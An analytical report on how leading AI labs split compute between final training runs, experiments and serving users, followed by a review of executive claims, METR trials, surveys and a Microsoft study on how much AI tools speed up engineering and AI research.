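Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A run of 10^25 FLOP is at the low end of the estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4o. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so at 30% utilisation the run would take about 9.4 million chip-hours and cost $19 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 15% utilisation it would cost twice as much.

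In 2024, OpenAI spent around $500 million on final training runs, about 7% of its compute budget. About two-thirds of the budget went to experiments and other development work, and about a quarter went to serving users.

Final training runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Chips often sit idle during other research because jobs fail or people need time to study the results, while engineers work hard to keep them busy during a final run. If final runs take 10% of R&D spending but use the chips twice as efficiently as other research, they account for about 18% of the computation.

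The share of R&D spending that goes to final training runs also depends on which models are counted. The 22.6% that Denain and Wu found for MiniMax includes Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. Final runs are a minority of R&D spending in both cases.

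About half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users in 2025, a larger share than before, as its customer base grew. Anthropic still spends more on research. Its IPO filing shows that most of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to R&D and, by its own estimate, less than a third went to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic thus spent at least $4.5 billion on research compute in six months, and perhaps as much as $6 billion, compared with about $5 billion for OpenAI in all of 2024.

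Research and inference are also becoming harder to separate, because researchers now run models to help with their work. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every month.

Roughly 38 of every 100 AI chips running at the end of 2025 were used by the five leading laboratories. If all five divided their compute as OpenAI did that year, about 19 of those chips were used for research and development. If final training runs took a tenth of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they used about two of the 19 chips, and experiments and other development work used the other 17.

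### Why training runs grow faster than spending

Since final training runs use so few of the world's chips, they can grow much faster than the total for a while. The growth rates below are all annual, but they cover different periods and come from different kinds of evidence.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the four big builders, since 2023 | 1.7x |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x |
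| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x |
| Cost of training the largest models | 3.5x |
| Training compute of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5x |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026. The training compute trend covers models that were among the five largest of their time, and their compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. The trend is less certain for recent years, because companies have released little information about their closed models since early 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave the growth rate as 4x to 5x. Individual companies don't always follow the trend. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5.

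The estimated growth rate of training costs has risen. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, reported growth equivalent to 2.8x per year. The current estimate is 3.5x per year, which means costs double in less than seven months.

The growth in training costs is consistent with the growth in training compute. If a company spends 3.5x as much on its largest run and each dollar buys 1.49x as much computing, the run gets 5.2x as much compute. The close match is partly luck, since the price trend covers only the years since 2023, but even the ends of that trend's 90% interval give 4.8x and 5.8x. Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute, and cheaper computing accounts for the rest.

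The same growth can also be broken down physically, into more chips, better chips and longer runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in the leading AI clusters grew 1.6x per year and the performance of each chip also grew 1.6x, which together make clusters about 2.5x as powerful each year. Final runs have been getting longer as well. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 large language models whose training time was known and found growth of 1.4x per year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. Multiplying the three factors gives

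1.6 × 1.6 × 1.4 ≈ 3.6

This falls short of 5x, probably in part because the study of clusters measured 16-bit arithmetic, while major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers, which chips can process about twice as fast. Companies may also have given their biggest runs a larger part of each cluster, or spread those runs over more than one cluster. The study's dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so its growth rates could also be somewhat inaccurate.

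The compute used for a company's largest training run can grow faster than its spending on compute. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on compute one year and $2 billion the next, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute in the second year. It then has three times as much compute. If it also raises the share that goes to its largest run from 10% to 15%, perhaps by using the same chips for longer, that run gets 4.5 times as much compute on only twice the spending. Experiments and customers then get a smaller share.

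The actual laboratories seem to have relied less on that last step. The cost of the largest runs has grown at about the same rate as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total compute bills, so there is no need to assume that final runs take a growing share of each company's budget. Training compute has grown faster than capital expenditure mainly because the leading laboratories' own spending has too, which lets them rent a growing share of the world's chips.

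The world's chipmakers had sold roughly 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, so even a cluster of 100,000 H100s for GPT-4.5 would have been about 1.5% of the total. A share that small can double several times, but it can't keep doubling for long. Longer training runs also use more compute, but runs of more than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile.

### The largest data centres

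The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly as much compute as OpenAI had in all its data centres at the end of 2025, and 15 to 38 times as much as the cluster Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used for GPT-4.5. China's sites are much smaller. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

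Colossus 2's size is roughly in line with the past growth of the largest clusters. The first Colossus had 200,000 chips in 2024. If each was about as powerful as an H100, the largest site has grown about 7.5x in two years, or 2.7x per year. But SpaceXAI doesn't use all of Colossus 2 for its own models, because Anthropic rents part of it.

Meta is building a larger data centre, Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Hyperion would then have about 2.5 times the capacity that Colossus 2 has now, some 14 months earlier. Data centres of a gigawatt or more take about two years to build, so most of the sites that will hold the largest training runs of 2028 are already under construction or about to be.

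## Where does the figure of about 10% come from?

Company leaders have estimated how much AI adds to their own engineering and research, and up to early 2026 most of their estimates were between 5% and 20%. "About 10%" is a fair summary, but only Google gave that exact number, and it measured something different from the others. The figure describes 2025, and higher estimates have since replaced it.

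### Google's estimate

In June 2025 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said that AI had increased Google's "engineering velocity" by 10%. He considered this the most important measure of AI's effect on the company's engineering (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). He admitted that it was hard to measure but said Google tried to do so rigorously. Two months later a Google executive repeated the estimate. *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter* (Fitzpatrick, 2025) attributes the gain to AI's help with code reviews, testing and migrations (moving old code to new systems) as well as with writing code.

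Google reportedly measures velocity by the engineering hours that AI frees each week. On that measure, a 10% gain means that an engineer does 44 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, or finishes the old workload about 3.6 hours early. Neither Pichai nor Fitzpatrick explained how Google calculates the hours or published any data. Nobody can observe how long the same work would have taken without AI, so Google has to estimate it. If it compares engineers who use AI with engineers who don't, the faster engineers may simply have adopted AI first, and if it asks engineers how much time they saved, their answers are guesses.

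The estimate covers tens of thousands of engineers across the company, including those who work on products such as Gmail and Android, so it is weak evidence about the much smaller group who develop Google's AI models. AI researchers might gain more than the average engineer because they write many small experimental programs that AI handles well, or less because they spend more of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

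Lex Fridman, who programs on the side, told Pichai that AI made him feel about five times as productive. Pichai replied that 10% was "a massive number" for an organisation as large as Google. A 10% gain is like having 1,000 more engineers for every 10,000. Pichai still planned to hire more engineers the following year, and expected the next big gain to come from more reliable AI agents.

### Amodei's estimates

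Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different kind of estimate in February 2026. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked why the company with the best coding model had not pulled ahead of its competitors if such models made their developers so productive. Amodei answered that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with maybe 5% six months earlier. He said 5% had been too small to matter, but he expected the advantage to snowball.

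Economists use "total factor productivity" to mean output relative to all inputs, including labour and capital. In AI research, much of the capital is chips. If Amodei was using the term in this sense, the estimate already accounts for faster researchers not getting more chips, which makes it closer to a research speed-up than to Google's engineering velocity. But Amodei didn't define the term or say how much of Anthropic's work it covered. The number was a personal judgement, and Amodei mentioned no measurement behind it.

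Amodei discussed this again in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang. A photograph in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, dates the interview to 30 April 2026, but Bloomberg didn't release the extended version until June. Amodei reportedly put the gain in total factor productivity from AI at 20–30%, up from 10–15% a year earlier. These figures come from a list that paraphrases his answers, published with the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

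The two interviews together give four estimates:

| Period described | Gain | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 10–15% | April 2026 |
| About August 2025 | maybe 5% | February 2026 |
| February 2026 | 15–20% | February 2026 |
| April 2026 | 20–30% | April 2026 |

The two estimates for 2026 are consistent, but the two for 2025 conflict. If both 2025 estimates were right, the gain would have fallen by at least half in a few months, while Anthropic's models were improving and its staff were using them more. Amodei may have meant slightly different things by "speed up" and "productivity", or used "a year ago" loosely. Most likely, both estimates were rough recollections.

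The discrepancy greatly affects any forecast based on these numbers. The gain tripled or quadrupled in six months according to the February account, but only doubled in a year according to the April account. Starting from 25% in April 2026, the gain would reach 50% after another year at the slower rate, or more than 200% at the faster rate.

Amodei had also given a far higher figure in October 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reported a roughly tenfold rise in team productivity, citing his on-stage conversation with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. A few teams might have produced ten times as much code while the company as a whole gained 5% to 20%, but a tenfold gain in useful work across most teams would be very hard to reconcile with the later estimates.

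The low estimates are probably more credible than the tenfold one, since Amodei has an incentive to make AI progress look fast. But a small gain was also a convenient answer to Patel's question about why competitors were keeping up.

### Estimates from staff and outsiders

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than Amodei's 5%. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude, the company's AI model, in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive on average. They said the gain had been 20% a year earlier.

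Part of the difference comes from what people were counting. The employees said 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. That is about 16% of all their work (0.59 × 0.27). If this extra work had no value, the 50% gain would shrink to about 26% (1.5 × 0.84). It did have some value, so the adjusted figure should be somewhere between 26% and 50%.

The employees were also rating their own productivity, while a total factor estimate takes account of compute. With Greenblatt's weights, a labour gain of 26% to 50% would speed up overall AI progress by about 9% to 17%. This is still more than Amodei's 5%, but no longer ten times as much. The rest of the gap could be due to employees overestimating their own gains.

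In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that AI tools were making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive at the start of April 2026, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Engineering here includes writing code, making design decisions and meeting with other engineers. Greenblatt estimated that overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

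To see how a 60% gain can shrink to 15% or 20%, suppose for illustration that engineering accounts for 70% of research labour and AI helps with nothing else. A 1.6x engineering speed-up then becomes a labour gain of about 1.39x (1.6^0.7). Because research also needs compute, this speeds up the search for better methods by only about 1.20x (1.39^0.55). Greenblatt thinks better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. If they account for 70%, the overall speed-up is about 1.14x, just below Greenblatt's range of 15% to 20%.

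Greenblatt's 1.6x is a serial uplift for engineering work. Greenblatt thinks that engineers asked how long their current work would take without AI could give answers of 3x to 20x. The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported the same month falls within this range, so it may be compatible with Greenblatt's much lower estimate.

Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, had also become more cautious. In December 2025 it pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by about three to five years. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to lower expectations of how far AI would speed up research before coding was fully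 automated.

A few weeks later, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure covers a range of quantitative predictions, so it can't be converted into an estimate of how much AI was helping researchers.

### Which figures can be compared?

The table expresses every estimate as a percentage gain, so Greenblatt's 1.6x appears as 60%.

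| Date | Speaker | Population | Quantity and gain | Method | Data published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sundar Pichai | All Google engineers | Engineering velocity, 10% | Company estimate, reportedly of hours freed per week | No |
| August 2025 | Anthropic staff | 132 engineers and researchers | Own productivity, 50% | Survey | Results and questions |
| February 2026 | Dario Amodei | Not specified, probably Anthropic | "Total factor" speed-up, 15–20% | Personal estimate | No |
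| April 2026 | Ryan Greenblatt | OpenAI and Anthropic | Engineering, 60%; overall AI progress, 15–20% | Outsider's judgement | No |
| April 2026 | Dario Amodei | Not specified, probably Anthropic | Total factor productivity, 20–30% | Not stated | No |
| For 2026 | Ryan Greenblatt | Not specified | Speed-up from AI, 15–30% | Forecast | No |

Pichai's 10% for Google and Amodei's figures don't belong on the same trend line, because Pichai's estimate is about engineers' time. Under Greenblatt's weights, a 10% gain in labour would speed up research by only about 5%. Pichai's 10% and the 5% that Amodei recalled for the same summer could therefore describe gains of similar size, although the companies and their staff are very different.

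Google's 10% is easier to compare with Greenblatt's 40% for engineering at the start of 2026, since both concern engineering work, though models improved in the half-year between them. Greenblatt also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI benefit more than Google DeepMind because DeepMind's models are worse at coding, unless most of its staff are using Anthropic's models.

Amodei's estimate of 15–20% for February matches Greenblatt's estimate for overall progress in April, if Amodei's "total factor" means roughly the same thing as overall progress. The match is weak evidence that the number is right, because neither of them measured it and Greenblatt could have known of Amodei's estimate.

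These estimates were out of date by autumn 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in its September documentation for the Opus 5.5 model, and later estimates are near 2x. Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was therefore also too low.

### Why AI can write most of the code and save little time

When Pichai gave the 10% figure, engineers at Google were using AI suggestions in about 30% of their code. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October 2025, he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then limited the claim to "many teams".

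Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this. Greenblatt, relying partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote around 50% of merged code (code added to a shared codebase). Including single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%. Greenblatt warned against trusting Amodei's offhand statements unless something more official and precise supports them. Greenblatt also thought that even if AI did write 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive as they would be without it.

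The main reason is that engineers spend only part of their time writing code. The time AI saves is roughly

time saved = share of the week spent coding × share of code AI writes × share of time AI saves on that code

If AI saves a fraction T of the week, the same work takes 1 − T of the time, so the gain in speed is 1 ÷ (1 − T) − 1. The table shows this gain for an engineer assumed, for illustration, to spend 30% of the week writing code.

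| AI's share of the code | AI saves all the time on it | AI saves half | AI saves a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 90% | 37% | 16% | 10% |
| 100% | 43% | 18% | 11% |

A company could therefore gain 10% whether it reports that AI writes 30% of its code or 90%. In the 90% case, each piece of AI-written code takes two-thirds as long as writing it by hand, because the engineer has to describe the task, check the result and fix mistakes. Google's estimate also includes time saved on reviews, testing and migrations, so AI may not have saved all the time engineers would have spent writing its share of the code.

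Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, this engineer would be only 43% faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. Amodei also mentioned the law to Patel.

A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that if AI wrote 90% of committed code and reviewers maintained standards, engineers should be at least four times as productive. To do the same work four times as fast, engineers would have to save 75% of their week. Even if the AI-written code took no human time, coding would need to have filled 83% of the week before AI (0.75 ÷ 0.9). Few engineering jobs involve that much coding, particularly if "engineering" includes meetings and design. The objection would be stronger if engineers spent the saved time producing much more code, and if the extra code were as useful as the old.

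But the extra code is often less useful, which is a second reason AI's share of code doesn't match its effect on productivity. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines by hand each week, then starts using AI to produce another 9,000 lines of dashboards and convenience scripts. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but the original work takes just as long as before.

Anthropic's survey contains signs of both problems. Some engineers spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, mostly because they had to debug its code and understand work they hadn't written. More than half of respondents said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work.

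Patel pointed out to Amodei that compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions, already "write" all the lines of software in a sense. Amodei agreed that the share of lines AI writes was "a very weak criterion". A stronger test is how much of a software engineer's whole job AI can do, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos. Even if AI did all of today's tasks, Amodei expected engineers to find new work at a higher level, such as managing AI systems.

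AI's share of code has grown quickly since these estimates were made. At Google it rose from 30% in mid-2025 to 50% that autumn and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If Google's engineers spend 30% of their week coding and AI halves the time needed for the code it writes, the rise from 30% to 75% would increase the gain from coding alone from about 5% to about 13%.

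## What do trials and surveys show about AI's effect on research and engineering work?

Researchers can check estimates like Pichai's and Amodei's by timing people who work with and without AI, or by asking many workers the same carefully worded question. METR has done both. In its first trial, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster. Later studies mostly point to gains, though much smaller than people report in surveys.

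### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

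Each developer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. Together they completed 246 jobs averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

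The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and found that S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. Experts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they had a fair idea of which jobs were long and which were short. Their time predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the jobs really took.

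The screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the developers' over-optimism about AI and the size of the projects. The slowdown was also larger on tasks the developers knew well, where they needed the least help. The study had only 16 developers, so the evidence for any single cause is weak.

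The trial doesn't show that later tools slow people down. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable models could speed up even these developers, and they had early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out tests and documentation. The trial also covered work on large, old projects with strict reviewers, whereas AI researchers often write small experimental programs. The finding most likely to apply to later tools and other kinds of work is that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is saving them time.

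### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 jobs in 143 projects, some of them newer and smaller than those in the first trial. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
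| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The returning developers went from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up in less than a year. But both new intervals include zero, and the first trial's 19% slowdown is an average over all 16 developers, not just the 10 who returned. The new developers' small gain is a little surprising, because Becker and colleagues had thought AI would help more on new projects, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

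METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

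Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to two hours each and the other seven to nine hours each. If the developer submits only those seven, the trial measures a time saving of 10%, although the saving across all ten is 31%.

METR's own data contain some evidence of this effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on jobs that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. These gains are still modest, but the reanalysis could include only jobs that developers were willing to risk having to do without AI.

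Other problems can also make AI look less helpful than it was. Some developers didn't finish jobs after learning that they couldn't use AI for them, and one finished none of those jobs. If they gave up on the slowest jobs, the average time without AI looks too short. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report their hours. Someone might spend 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and another 45 minutes on something else while it runs. Recording that as an hour overstates the time they spent on the job by a factor of four.

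METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models materially speed up developers and that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably. It suggests that shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to comply.

### Studies of coding agents

Many other experiments have studied AI and programming, but most tested older tools. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomised. Nine measured time, four counted commits (saved changes to code) and one counted lines of code. The best-known results are a 56% faster completion time in an early trial of GitHub Copilot and a 26% rise in output in a set of company experiments. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that these studies tested tools that complete code or answer questions,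 not agents that do whole jobs. In the trial with the 56% result, people built a very basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in AI models' training data.

Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents provides better evidence on newer tools. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers who used GitHub's Copilot CLI or Anthropic's Claude Code between January and April 2026. Both agents can edit files and run commands on their own. The study counted merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone has accepted.

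Microsoft didn't assign the agents at random, so the researchers had to estimate what the users would have done without them. They compared engineers who used an agent in the second week of January with ten groups of colleagues who never used one. They fitted a model to 461 days of earlier data and used it to predict the users' output from that of their colleagues. The users merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, close to the zero they should find if the method works.

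Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. The researchers don't treat this as proof that agents caused the increase, since engineers may use agents most in weeks when their work suits an agent.

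The 24% estimate is more convincing, but it has weaknesses. Engineers who expected a busy spring of coding may have been the first to try the agents, and the October check wouldn't detect that. Pull requests also vary in size and usefulness. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. On the other hand, most AI tools were already available to everyone in the study, so 24% is what agents added to ordinary AI assistance, not the total effect of AI.

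If researchers at an AI company gained 24% in all their work, research would be about 13% faster under Greenblatt's weights (1.24^0.55). That is well above the 5% implied by Google's estimate, but far below a doubling.

The trial closest to AI research is METR's pilot with a model-training script, in which people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with the older Opus 4.6. It is also one of the few trials that compare two models. Field experiments so far compare having AI with not having it, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), so they can't show how much a better model adds. According to that paper's title, higher-scoring models did not help developers get more done in their everyday work. The two results may be compatible, because the people in METR's pilot had one clear target and could spend all eight hours on it, while everyday work includes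 reviews, meetings and waiting for other people. Predicting faster research from higher test scores assumes that the pilot is a better guide than developers' everyday work.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had 12 years of programming experience but only seven months with coding agents, and half regularly used Claude Code. METR found them through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded.

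The survey asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of that value they could have produced without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x, compared with 3x for speed.

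Comparing answers to the three value questions also shows whether they are consistent. Someone who would produce half the value without AI should need about two months without it to match one month's work with it, but answers to these two questions differed noticeably. The number of copies should have been larger than the number of months, because several people lose time coordinating with each other, but METR found no clear sign of this. The gap between 1.4x and 2x is therefore due more to how the questions were worded than to the workers.

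METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent reported 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The 1.3x is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting that spring, when AI was measurably slowing them down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so this doesn't prove its respondents wrong, but it is a reason to doubt both the 1.3x and the 2x.

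METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that their answers were more accurate because they knew about the first trial. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less.

Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value.

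As a further check, METR asked people how much of a month's salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for that month, and the median answer was 29%. That suggests they find AI very useful, but it can't confirm a doubling in value, since most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. People may also pay to avoid tedious work even if AI doesn't make them any faster.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

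Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview produced a higher figure than METR's. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than without any AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Very high answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

Anthropic estimated that the need for compute kept the gain in overall progress below 2x, and that a doubling would require about ten times as much uplift. It didn't claim that research was going four times as fast. Staff had credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions in its first weeks. When Anthropic followed these up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

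Greenblatt thinks 4x is very unlikely if it means researcher uplift, which would have to cover thinking and meetings as well as coding. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess in Redwood Research's critique is an uplift of about 1.55x for all research work and 1.75x for engineering alone. Greenblatt thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also choose a number closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

Anthropic's own arithmetic is another reason for doubt. Ten times the reported uplift is 40x, which under Greenblatt's formula would make research about 7.6 times as fast and overall progress about 5.4 times as fast, far more than double. For 40x to only double progress, labour would need a weight of about 0.25, which is below the range Greenblatt considers plausible. Either Anthropic thinks researchers' work matters much less to progress than most outside forecasters do, or the 4x doesn't measure researcher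 uplift. The second explanation seems more likely, since a quick poll would probably reflect how much faster people's current tasks had become.

Greenblatt disagreed with the survey, and if the uplift had really been 4x, Greenblatt's median forecast for the full automation of coding would have moved from four years away to about 1.3 years. Greenblatt also complained that Anthropic hadn't published the question or said how long people spent answering it. Anthropic later gave more details in its documentation for Opus 4.7.

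Greenblatt's 1.55x may have been too low. Kwa (2026) put researcher uplift above 2x, based on how much code Anthropic's staff merged in the following months, though others at METR disagree. Greenblatt's figure and the staff's are both guesses, and nobody has published a randomised trial of researchers inside a leading laboratory.

METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of 16 staff members who had used Opus 4.6. They estimated their own productivity gains at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. But METR's criticism concerns Anthropic's main use of the survey, which was to argue that the model couldn't automate research. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. As METR noted in its *Review of “Risks from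 automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, someone who chose that answer could have meant 0% or 49%.

Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. It asked the five people whose answers implied a higher risk to clarify what they meant, but didn't ask those who gave reassuring answers. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic originally counted this as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

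For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic didn't question them further this time, but suspected that their numbers would have fallen if it had. These answers are hard to reconcile with a fourfold gain in all research work, unless a model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can still quadruple a team's output.

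### How biases affect the estimates

Survey estimates are probably too high because people **misjudge how long their work takes**. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, but it had raised it to 119%. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80). If Anthropic's staff and the respondents to METR's survey overestimated theirs by the same factor, the staff's 4x would become 2.7x and the respondents' 3x would become 2x. These figures are only illustrative, because no one knows whether people misjudge newer tools by as much. Some developers in the trial said AI made work less tiring, and people may mistake less effort for less time. They may also think first of the jobs that AI has shortened most.

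**Extra low-value tasks**, like the dashboard that the project barely needed, inflate measures of speed and output. A few such tasks can produce a reported gain as large as Anthropic's. In METR's example, an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The academic could honestly report a gain of almost 4x (0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9), even if AI did nothing for the rest of the week.

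Counts of code and pull requests are vulnerable to the same problem. Several engineers at Microsoft said that agents let them make changes they would never have attempted before. Some of those changes are surely valuable, but a count treats them all equally. AI can also increase the amount of code written for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a job to take. The work also took 19% longer, so counting lines would have shown a large gain despite the slowdown.

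METR's trials avoid most of this bias because the developers chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. But such trials can leave out valuable work that people would take on only with AI, and so underestimate the total benefit.

The selection of participants and tasks can bias an estimate in either direction. In METR's second trial, the keenest AI users did not take part and others withheld the tasks that AI would have shortened most, so the estimates are probably too low. In surveys, people who have thought most about AI or use it most may be more likely to reply. Heavier users report larger gains, so this would make the median too high. The Microsoft estimate covers engineers who adopted agents early and already merged code regularly, and later adopters may gain less.

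The second trial's estimates are therefore best read as a lower limit on the gain, and the survey's answers about value as a likely upper limit. So the gain for experienced programmers around the start of 2026 was probably between 1.04x and 2x. AI researchers could fall outside this wide range because their work is different, but the range makes a typical gain of 4x look doubtful.

**Learning effects** can make early estimates too low if people are still getting used to a tool. Fewer than half of the developers in METR's first trial had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Agents may take longer to master, because users must learn to divide up work and run several jobs at once.

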